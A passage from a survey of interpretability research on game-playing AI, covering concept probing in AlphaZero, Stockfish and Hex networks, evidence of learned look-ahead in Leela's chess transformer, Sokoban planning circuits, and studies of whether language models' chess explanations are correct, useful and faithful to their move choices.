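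This agreement makes it more believable that the probes measured something real. It does not show that learning a concept caused a change in the openings, because many things improve at once during training. Nor could anyone have predicted from the concepts which opening AlphaZero would choose. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, but the reply to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, varied between runs. Two of four runs gave about 90 percent probability to the knight move 3...Nf6, while the other two gave almost as much to the pawn move 3...a6.

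The most important limit is that the team studied AlphaZero's network and not its search. The results describe what the network computes from a single position, which the team compared to a player's intuition. The results cannot show which concept, if any, determined a move that AlphaZero chose by search.

The team also made clear that probes establish only a correlation. The usual remedy is to change the concept and see what happens, but chess concepts depend on each other. For example, if White can capture a black queen that is shielding its king from check, moving the queen out of danger would expose the king. Changing "White can capture the queen" would therefore also change "Black is in check".

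Another problem is that the labels come from Stockfish's formulas, which are only one way to define ideas such as king safety. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took labels from people instead. It used comments on 10,000 Go games to train linear probes to predict, from a network's activations, when a commentator would mention terms such as "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move. With either kind of label, a probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for, so looking for concepts that people lack requires other methods.

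### Stockfish's network and its old terms, 2023

When Stockfish still had both a hand-tuned evaluation and a neural network, researchers could ask how much of one was left in the other. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* did this for version 14.1 by using the hand-tuned terms to predict the network's score. These are some of the terms' contributions to the variation in each evaluation:

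| Term | Neural network | Hand-tuned evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 41.2% | 57.3% |
| Winnable | 18.7% | 14.7% |
| Passed pawns | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Mobility | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| King safety | 1.9% | 8.6% |

It is unclear how much of the variation in the network's score the terms explain together. According to the text, they explain less than half, but their contributions in the full table add up to about 75 percent. Either way, a substantial part of the variation remains unexplained.

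The researchers also trained probes on the network's input and its first hidden layer. All the concepts were easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. The score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for space barely changed. King safety and threats had the lowest scores.

The hand-tuned evaluation tended to overestimate attacks on the king, so the researchers concluded that the network had found its own, better way to assess king safety. A low score may therefore mean that the programmers defined the concept poorly, rather than that the network lacks it.

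A network can evidently learn to recognize threats just by learning to score positions. In the study, Stockfish's network recognized forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search, even though it has no policy output. This corrects the AlphaZero team's suggestion that their network's ability to recognize threats was linked to the training of its policy output.

### Testing use as well as representation in Hex

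Researchers can test whether a program uses a concept by setting up positions where it needs the concept to win. Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this for an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022). In Hex, players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The game is convenient for this test because its basic patterns have exact consequences. In a "bridge", for example, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent fills one, the owner can connect the pieces by filling the other.

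Lovering and colleagues tested nine such patterns. For each one, they generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained linear probes on every layer. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the geometry of the game. They counted only how much better the probes did on the original boards than on the rearranged ones. The probes easily detected "ladders", which are patterns along the edge of the board, but they did nearly as well on the rearranged boards, perhaps because ladders can occur in only a few places.

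The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern, on which the program would win if it answered correctly and lose otherwise. By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help a player connect. It did worse with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted a move on one in 25 percent of these tests. But a wasted move makes no difference in a game that is already decided, so training may not have discouraged it.

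The program began to improve on the behavioural tests before the patterns became easier to read from its network. Lovering and colleagues concluded that the search finds a pattern first and the network learns it later by imitating the search. Studying only the network of such a program can therefore miss patterns that the search already uses.

Patterns that won the game at once were most readable in the final layers, while those that mattered only later were most readable in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues saw a similar division in the AlphaZero results, where readability peaked in later layers for check than for material imbalance. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* extended the AlphaZero findings to networks that imitate human players. Simple concepts were most readable early in these networks, and complex ones emerged later. Many concepts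 were easier to read in networks that imitated stronger players.

The two kinds of test in the Hex study show that the network represents the patterns and that the program can use them, but not that the program uses the representation the probe found. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program went wrong on the same boards as the probe.

### Readable concepts and important ones

In 2024, Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how well a probe's score reflects a concept's importance to the engine. They trained Stockfish 15.1's network again without any positions that contained a certain concept, and had the result play 9,000 games against a normally trained version. The loss of strength was their measure of importance:

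| Positions left out of training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was deliberately useless, and its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Linear probes scored highest for the queen and lowest for the five pawns, but they scored almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the bishop pair was worth twice as much. Overall, the correlation between probe accuracy and Elo lost was 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for probes that were small neural networks.

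The drop in a probe's accuracy when the network was trained without the concept was a better guide to the concept's importance. It correlated with importance at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural ones. Comparing the network with an untrained one, a common control, did not help. However, retraining a network for every concept takes a lot of computation, and outsiders cannot do it for a system like AlphaZero.

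These correlations are based on only six concepts. If accuracy and importance were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as 0.69 would occur about one time in eight. Leaving out positions may also deprive the network of other useful knowledge. The bishop and knight example is more convincing than the correlations because it shows directly that two equally readable concepts can differ in importance.

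Probes can also miss information that a network holds, so a linear probe's falling score does not show that a concept has disappeared. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chessboard into 32 numbers and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. The information in the rebuilt board must have passed through those numbers. Yet as training continued, a linear probe became worse at detecting from them whether White had a queen, while a neural probe followed the network's progress more closely.

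### Shuffled starting positions, 2025

If a network has learned a concept and not just familiar arrangements of pieces, it should still be possible to read the concept from the network in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The network was a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts.

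The sparse linear probes, trained on standard positions, gave these results. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

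Lomasov and colleagues describe a drop of 10 to 20 percent and conclude that the model relies on memorized patterns. The drops in this table are smaller, between 4 and 11 percentage points, and every concept remains well above chance. Part of the drop may come from the probes, which were trained on a small set of standard positions. Lomasov and colleagues' neural probe did worst, whereas Pálsson and Björnsson, who trained on a million positions, found that neural probes worked best.

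Lomasov and colleagues also compared four of the model's 18 layers. In layers 2 and 5, the sparse probe was correct about 80 to 85 percent of the time for the clearer concepts. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50 to 65 percent. They take this to mean that the model's thinking becomes "alien" as it approaches a decision.

The numbers fit the decline that the AlphaZero team saw for some concepts, but they are not conclusive. The later layers may store the concepts in a form that these probes cannot detect, or may have finished using them. The early scores may also be too high, because the model's input includes a candidate move as well as the board. A probe for "advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn" might just detect a pawn move in that input. Lomasov and colleagues do not report a probe on the raw input, which would have tested this.

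### Changing the network

Intervening in a network and watching its move change gives more direct evidence that it uses a concept. Sandmann and colleagues did this with the puzzles in which an earlier layer of a Leela network selected the solution but the final output did not. In 87 percent of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network chose a quiet move instead. They measured which human concepts, including king safety and threats, each layer favoured, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured safety over aggression.

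Steering the network against these preferences led it to solve 71.7 percent of the puzzles. So people can still describe part of what this network's late layers do in familiar terms, and that part affects the move. The result applies only to these selected puzzles, so it does not show how often a preference for safety decides an ordinary move.

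## Finding look-ahead inside the network

Sandmann and colleagues describe a chess puzzle in which Black can sacrifice a knight and then give checkmate with a rook. Leela's network gives the sacrifice a probability of 88 percent before any search. A log of Monte Carlo tree search would record this number as the move's prior, but not how the network arrived at it. The network may have responded to a familiar arrangement of pieces, or it may have represented the capture of the knight and the mate that follows. In the second case, part of the look-ahead behind the move never appears in the search tree. Researchers have to examine the network's activations to find out which happened.

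### One token per square

Most of this research uses a single Leela network, with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied it without search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer, the design behind language models. Each of the 64 squares is a token, much like a word in a language model, so each square has its own activations in every layer.

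Components called attention heads carry information between squares. Each layer has 24 heads, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links, one for each ordered pair of squares. The head recomputes the strength of these links for every position. The final score of a move depends only on the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved in them.

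They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They count each player's moves separately, so the "third move" is the solver's second move. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White mates with a rook on h4.

They wanted puzzles that rules of thumb could not solve, so they dropped any in which a much smaller network gave one of the solver's moves a probability above 10 percent. They also required Leela to give each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50 percent, and the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

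### Three tests for the third move

Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on the activations in one place. The researcher runs the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one, copies the activations of one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run, and lets the original run continue. If this lowers the probability of the right move, that probability depended on information stored on that square.

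Jenner and colleagues altered each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They chose changes that cut Leela's probability for the solution below 10 percent but hardly affected the smaller network, so that the difference between the original and altered positions would involve more than rules of thumb. They measured the effect of patching as the fall in the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of the right move.

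The altered square mattered most in the early layers. In the late layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, as expected, since the policy output reads the move there. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, the largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

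Information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the first move. A head in layer 12, labeled L12H12, often carries it. Setting the head's link between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. It is striking that one of the network's roughly 1.5 million links matters this much, even in a minority of puzzles.

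Other heads have links that follow the moves of a particular piece. The team inspected the heads and found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they cut the rook heads' links out of the square where the rook landed, except the link to its starting square. The network could then still represent the move but not what the rook would do afterward. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles with more than three moves. Cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

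Finally, the team trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

where h_y is the set of activations on that square and h₁ is the set on the landing square of the first move. Training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for where the third move lands. After layer 12 the prediction was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for probes on a copy of the network with random weights.

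These tests support one another. The probe shows that the network represents the future move, and the other two show that its choice depends on information stored on that move's square. But the filters kept only 2.5 percent of the original puzzles, all positions that Leela solves and where the reply is nearly forced, so the 92 percent figure does not apply to ordinary positions with several reasonable replies.

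The filters also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece, in 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original collection. In the other 17 percent, most of the effects were weaker, and the result for L12H12 was reversed, with more damage from cutting the other 4,095 links than from cutting the one. The evidence for this link therefore comes mainly from sacrifices.

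### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated the tests on the same network with longer lines, and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most groups, although its size varied greatly. For the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence is much weaker for the seventh move.

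L12H12 was most active when a player moved to a square, the opponent captured there, and the player then moved somewhere else. It responded to this pattern both at the start of a line and later, which suggests that the network reuses a general mechanism. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines. In three-move puzzles where every move landed on a different square, no single head stood out.

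Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each position. Searching requires comparing lines, so they did not claim that the network searches. Cruz looked for positions with two plausible lines. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met the test's requirements, which included two first moves that the network gave at least 30 percent probability each and a predictable continuation after both. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line.

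We would expect this if the network compared the lines, but the effects were modest, and the four groups contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could in principle learn "sacrifice here if a rook can reach that file" as one pattern, and its choice would then depend on both squares.

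*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines BT4, a newer Leela network. The researchers approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and removed features to find which ones each move depended on. They compared the 100 most influential features for the network's first choice with those for its second choice. On average, only 7 percent of the features on either list appeared on both, and 1.6 percent when the network clearly preferred one move. BT4 thus seems to process candidate moves largely separately. One of the study's worked examples also recovers the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues reported, but separate processing alone does not show that the network looks ahead.

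### A fuller account in Sokoban

None of the Leela studies explains how the network works out a line. Researchers have come closer with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The Sokoban networks run the same few layers repeatedly before each move, so researchers can watch a plan develop.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction in which the network would next push a box off each square. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move. The team then altered the activations to make the network take a longer route than usual. This worked in 90 to 99 percent of attempts for the player's route and 56 to 81 percent for a box's route, depending on the layer.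 Random changes of similar size worked at most about a third of the time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that such a network sometimes delays an irreversible move, which gives it more time to improve its plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues identified much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain activations represent steps such as "push a box right from this square". The network's weights extend a path forward from each box and backward from each target, one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can take over.

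When the team erased what the network had stored in its 59 path channels, the groups of activations that hold these plans, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing what was stored in the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The team also used its account to extend what the network could do. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as large. They could not interpret 21 of the channels, and a Sokoban network of this kind has only about a hundredth as many parameters as Leela's. Still, nobody understands Leela's look-ahead well enough to make a comparable change.

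### A policy at every layer

A network may find the right line and still not play the right move. Sandmann and colleagues studied this in the same Leela network by checking which move it would choose if it stopped early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a certain point and passed the result to the policy output. This produces a full set of move probabilities for every layer.

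They had these shortened networks play one another. The one that stopped at layer 5 reached 993 Elo, layer 10 reached 1,082, layer 13 reached 1,670 and the full network reached 2,268. The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last. The top-ranked move can change several times from layer to layer. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, captures rank first in most of the early layers. A queen check that simply loses the queen ranks first in layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move does in layer 12. The sacrifice overtakes them in the last two layers.

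Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if its solution leads in an earlier layer but not in the final output. In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, 57 percent of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of those the network solved. The team also applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to a larger collection, which left the set of 8,648 puzzles described earlier. Of these, 87 percent involve a sacrifice, partly because of the filters. About 46 percent of the set end in checkmate, roughly half of them in two moves.

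In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the solution than after the policy output's top move. But these estimates require giving the network the position after each move. In the original position, the value output gives only a 22 percent chance of a win on average, compared with 76 percent after the solution.

An earlier layer might also choose the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead tests on these puzzles. Patching gave a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The probe found the third move up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

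They then took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the solution first. Cutting the key link in L12H12 removed the solution from first place in 29.9 percent of them, while cutting all the head's other links did so in 9.8 percent. Cutting the key link and the corresponding link in a second head did so in 44.4 percent. These are minimum figures because the information can also travel by other routes. Look-ahead therefore produced the solution in many forgotten puzzles, but the experiment does not establish how many of the rest an earlier layer solved in some other way.

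### What overrides the solution

In 63 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first after the last round of attention, so the override happens mostly in the final step of the last layer. To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used terms from Stockfish's old hand-tuned evaluation, such as king safety. They defined a layer's preference for a concept c as

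Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. The sum is the average change in the concept if the program picked its moves according to that layer. The late layers' shift toward safety, mentioned earlier, shows up in this measure as a growing preference for protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This pattern alone does not show that the preference for safety causes the override. The team therefore used 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games to calculate which change in the activations would most increase the network's preference for each concept. They then pushed the activations in that direction or the opposite one. The best result came from reducing the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13. On the general collection, this raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4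 percent, measured on puzzles not used to choose the strength of the push. Random changes did substantially worse. With the best setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. This setting also produced the 71.7 percent recovery reported earlier, on forgotten puzzles that were not in the general collection.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the override. But the same change also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore earlier solutions. Part of the gain may come from making the network more aggressive on puzzles that reward aggression. The team checked whether the safety concepts just stand for captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that three of the four concepts helped more than this would predict. The team does not explain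 how the last layers produce the preference, and a higher puzzle score does not mean that the altered network would play better games.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a similar failure in BT4. White can give checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Removing the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, near the white king, raised the mating move's probability to 90.6 percent. The researchers conclude that BT4 gave too much weight to defence, but this evidence comes from a single position. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks but tested the cause in only one network. Whether networks outside the Leela family behave the same way is unknown.

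The network seems to fail on the forgotten puzzles because it applies a generally sensible preference to unusual positions, not because training taught it to avoid these moves. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to prefer the solution. The training search gives the solution 93 percent of its visits on average, and the solution was its most visited move in 99.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

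### With the search switched on

As described earlier, Leela's search corrects most of these errors. To measure the effect of the last layer, Sandmann and colleagues also ran a version of the engine that takes its priors from layer 13. The table shows how often each version played the first move of the solution:

| Puzzles | Source of the priors | 1 position | 8 positions | 128 positions | 2,048 positions |
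|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 0 and 100 percent in the first column follow from how the team selected the puzzles, because an engine that searches one position plays the move ranked first in the policy output. With more search, the choice of layer soon matters little. The final layer slows the engine on the forgotten puzzles and helps on the others mainly when the search is very short.

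The experiment counted only the first move of each puzzle, so the search could still miss an overridden reply deeper in the tree, where positions get few visits. None of these studies measured how much the network's internal look-ahead contributes to the moves Leela chooses in matches. Jenner and colleagues tested the network only without search, as did Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues did not cut the look-ahead links while the search was running.

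## Putting an engine's reasons into words and scoring the result

The studies of Leela's network can show that a move depends on a rook reaching h4 later, but they produce measurements rather than the verbal explanation a player wants. A program can produce that explanation by translating the engine's best lines into prose, or by naming the concepts that separate the engine's move from a weaker one. A developer can also train a single model to choose moves and explain them. Programs of all three kinds exist, but their developers score them differently, so a high score may mean that the text is true, that it helps a player find the moves, or that its ideas hold in other positions.

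### Fluent comments and false claims

According to *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024), the first commentary program based on a neural language model appeared in 2018 and learned from comments on a chess forum. Later programs added an engine's verdict on the move. Because a verdict doesn't explain why a move is good or bad, Kim and colleagues also supplied concepts. They trained probes on a Leela network to score concepts such as king safety, compared the scores before and after a move, and gave the concepts whose scores changed most to the language model GPT-4o.

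Five players with Chess.com ratings above 1500 judged the comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's comments scored 0.36 for correctness when it worked alone, 0.43 when it was given an engine's evaluation and 0.60 when it was given the concepts as well. The forum users' comments scored 0.62. The concepts helped most with tactics. With the full method, 28 percent of comments misjudged a long-term advantage, the same share as with GPT-4o alone.

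Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, check comments one claim at a time. If a comment says that the queen on e4 attacks a bishop on b4, a program checks this against the board. GPT-5.4 got 22 percent of such claims wrong on its own and 9.2 percent wrong when it could consult Stockfish and other chess tools. But with or without the tools, it mentioned only 44 percent of the ideas that human experts considered important. The best system in the study mentioned 58 percent.

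These checks matter because language models are poor at judging chess prose. Kim and colleagues had also built an automatic judge, a language model that is given an engine's evaluation. Hebbar and colleagues ran this judge on 451 comments in which at least half of the checkable claims were false, and it rated a third of the comments highly for relevance. Hebbar and colleagues' own checker is better at finding errors than at confirming true claims. Human annotators agreed with 83 to 94 percent of its rejections but only 14 to 57 percent of its approvals, so the real error rates may be higher than those it measured.

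### Motifs as small programs

A claim can also be true without explaining anything. Press and Golubev give an example in which the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the first move and false after the second, but the pawn is not why the first move is better.

To expose such explanations, they tested whether an idea holds in positions the writer has not seen. They expressed each idea, or motif, as a short Python function that returns true or false for a position. For 100 positions from master games, they took Stockfish's best move, which kept an advantage of about a pawn, and a weaker move that lost that advantage. Stockfish then continued from each move along several lines until the position was quiet. A good motif should be true in the "positive" positions that follow the best move and false in the "negative"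 ones that follow the weaker move.

A motif that checks for the pawn on d6 would pass this test, so Press and Golubev added "nearby negatives". Each one follows the best move and a good continuation until the player with the advantage loses it by making a weaker move. The line leading to this board differs from a positive one only in its last two plies. The pawn is still on d6, so the motif returns true when it should return false.

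A language model proposes motifs based on four positives and four negatives. The test then runs each motif on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight nearby negatives. The motif's score is the lowest of its success rates on the three groups, so a motif that fails on one group scores low even if it does well on the others.

When Press and Golubev simply asked Anthropic's model Fable 5 for motifs, it averaged 3.1 percent. One of its motifs checked only for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. This matched the examples but also every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

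Their method, BinProp, first builds a library of general motifs. It uses 100,000 positions in which the player to move is better by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns and 100,000 in which that player is worse by the same amount. Each of its 100 rounds works like this:

1. The language model proposes a motif as code.
2. The program runs the code on both sets and calculates the separation score Δ, which is the share of winning positions where the motif is true minus the share of losing positions where it is true.
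3. The program rejects the motif if Δ is 1 percentage point or less.
4. If an existing motif covers more than 70 percent of the winning positions where the new one is true, the program keeps whichever has the higher Δ.
5. The model receives the result, with examples of where a rejected motif went wrong, and tries again.

For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 points.

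To explain a particular move, BinProp searches the library for motifs that also fit the eight example positions. It scores each motif by multiplying its Δ by its fit, which is the lower of its success rates on the positive and negative examples, and picks the top three. A program then traces which facts on the board made a motif true. In a 2022 game between Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, a motif about pressure on the king was true because White's bishop attacked g6 and h7, White's queen attacked f8, and Black had no attacks near White's king. A language model turns such facts into readable sentences.

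BinProp raised the average score of all eight language models in the test. These are some of the results:

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |

DeepSeek's gain is small enough to be due to chance. The method also improved all eight models in Go and shogi. In draughts it improved seven, but Fable 5 fell from 35.5 to 24.1 percent.

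Even the best chess result is low. A function that returned true or false at random on each board would average about 35 percent under this scoring rule. Real motifs can score lower because they tend to return the same value on similar boards, so a motif that misclassifies one nearby negative often misclassifies all of them. BinProp would reject the random function because it returns true no more often in winning positions than in losing ones. The score is therefore better for comparing methods than for judging how many explanations are good.

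Some evidence suggests that the comparison is meaningful. Press and Golubev built small evaluation functions, much like hand-tuned ones, by giving a weight to each motif in sets of ten. Functions built from higher-scoring motifs more often ranked two continuations in the same order as Stockfish, with a correlation of 0.66.

It is less clear which parts of BinProp are responsible. Checking motifs against the example positions is essential, since the score of one model, Qwen3.5, fell from 17.8 to 1.6 percent without that check. But choosing at random among the motifs that passed the check worked about as well as BinProp's ranking. In short trial runs, three of the four best models found better motifs without feedback.

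### What titled players preferred

Fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE Masters, compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. Each question showed two positions and two explanations by the same language model, and the player chose the one that better explained why one position was better for White or Black. The players did not know which method produced which explanation.

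Players preferred BinProp in 59.9 percent of 232 answers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the result is compatible with no preference. On questions where everyone agreed, the figure rose to 74.6 percent, but this covers only 71 answers and the interval is wider. Two players who judged the same question chose the same explanation only 63 percent of the time.

The study also measured which text seemed better, but not whether the players could use it. The players read prose, while the generalization score is computed from the code behind it, so a motif can score well on the 24 boards and still lead to a confusing paragraph.

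A high score also doesn't mean that an explanation is faithful to the engine, as Press and Golubev acknowledge. BinProp uses Stockfish's moves and evaluations but not the computation that produced them.

### A model that plays and explains

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connect the explanation more closely to the choice of move. Their model, QUEEN, joins a Leela network to a language model with about three billion parameters. The Leela network processes the board position, and added layers let the language model use that network's activations as it generates text.

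The team first trained the added layers to interpret the activations, using questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces attack d5 after a certain pawn move. They then trained the whole model to write explanations, using about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. At this stage, the model had a rating of 1782 and often recommended poor or illegal moves.

The team then improved QUEEN with a procedure modelled on AlphaZero's training, using text in place of move probabilities. QUEEN picks three promising moves in a position and writes an explanation of the position after each. Another language model merges these into one explanation of the original position, including why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. QUEEN then learns to write the merged text directly, without going through the three later positions.

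Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697, though it dropped once. On the same scale, the median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2730, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general language models tested, reached 2201. Each rating is based on only 32 games. Stockfish also helped QUEEN by supplying a good move when all three of QUEEN's were bad and by filtering out merged explanations with worse lines.

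QUEEN still plays worse than the Leela network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues call this gap a form of "verbalization debt", a term from *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026). That study trained one language model that received only a text summary of Leela's output and another that also received Leela's activations. The second did better on tasks such as commentary, and this advantage remained when the team enlarged the language model. QUEEN already has the activations, so it must lose information elsewhere, perhaps when it reads them or when it writes.

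QUEEN's reasons are weaker than its moves. In 1,000 positions from human games, its recommended move avoided a serious mistake 97.1 percent of the time, but only 66.6 percent of its predicted lines were free of mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, scored QUEEN's use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5 and its own at 3.61. Even a 3 on this scale means serious false claims about motifs. The team did not test the explanations on human readers. One published sample describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although knights start on b8 and g8.

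### Does the text report the cause of the move?

QUEEN writes its analysis before it states its move, so the analysis could influence the choice. But QUEEN could also select a move before writing anything and then justify it.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested one version of this worry, that QUEEN copies Leela's top move and makes up reasons for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8 percent of the time, so it often does more than copy. This does not show that the written reasons determined its choices, which could have depended on factors that never appear in the text.

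The training procedure gives reason for doubt, because the merging model picks the move by its evaluation and writes the prose afterwards. When it combines three explanations, it has to pick the move whose resulting position has the lowest evaluation for the opponent. If the evaluations are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68, it picks the first move. Under its instructions, the model may not override this choice "even if a child's narrative sounds more favorable", where a "child" is one of the later positions.

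These texts have some basis in analysis, because each number comes with an analysis of the position it describes. A statement that one move allows a strong reply may reflect the line behind that move's low evaluation, but a remark that the best move "centralizes the queen" may describe something that had no effect on any number. When QUEEN plays, it no longer makes the comparison. It writes as if it had examined several positions, but any such examination happens inside the network, and the text doesn't show whether it took place.

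A more direct test would change QUEEN's analysis partway through and see whether the move changed too. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report one, but Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, ran related tests on ordinary language models. One model explained its moves in endgame puzzles, and a second, Llama-3.3-70B, tried to work out each move from the board and the explanation. It succeeded 68 percent of the time with the full text, but only 7.3 percent when Parfenova removed all mention of the move. That was hardly better than the 4.7 percent it achieved from the board alone, so most of what the explanation communicated was the move itself.

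Text can still affect a model's choice of move. When another model received a short explanation from an unrelated puzzle, it ranked the right move among its top three in 26 percent of puzzles, down from 42 percent. QUEEN's words may therefore influence its moves, but that alone would not make them an accurate account of its reasons.

### Whether a reader plays better

Cui and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how useful the explanations are. They translate the engine's lines into words, but include more than the principal variation. For each puzzle, a program collects Stockfish's best move, the opponent's three strongest replies, Stockfish's answer to each reply, and so on. A language model turns this small tree into a short description, and a player solves the puzzle with the description in view.

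A player can follow a memorized main line without understanding what to do if the opponent deviates, so the test also tries up to three opposing moves at each turn and continues with the one the player answers worst. The result is Stockfish's estimate of the player's winning chance in the final position.

As the player, the language model o3 averaged 62 percent without help, 81 percent with a description, and 61 percent with a list of the puzzle's concepts, such as "fork".

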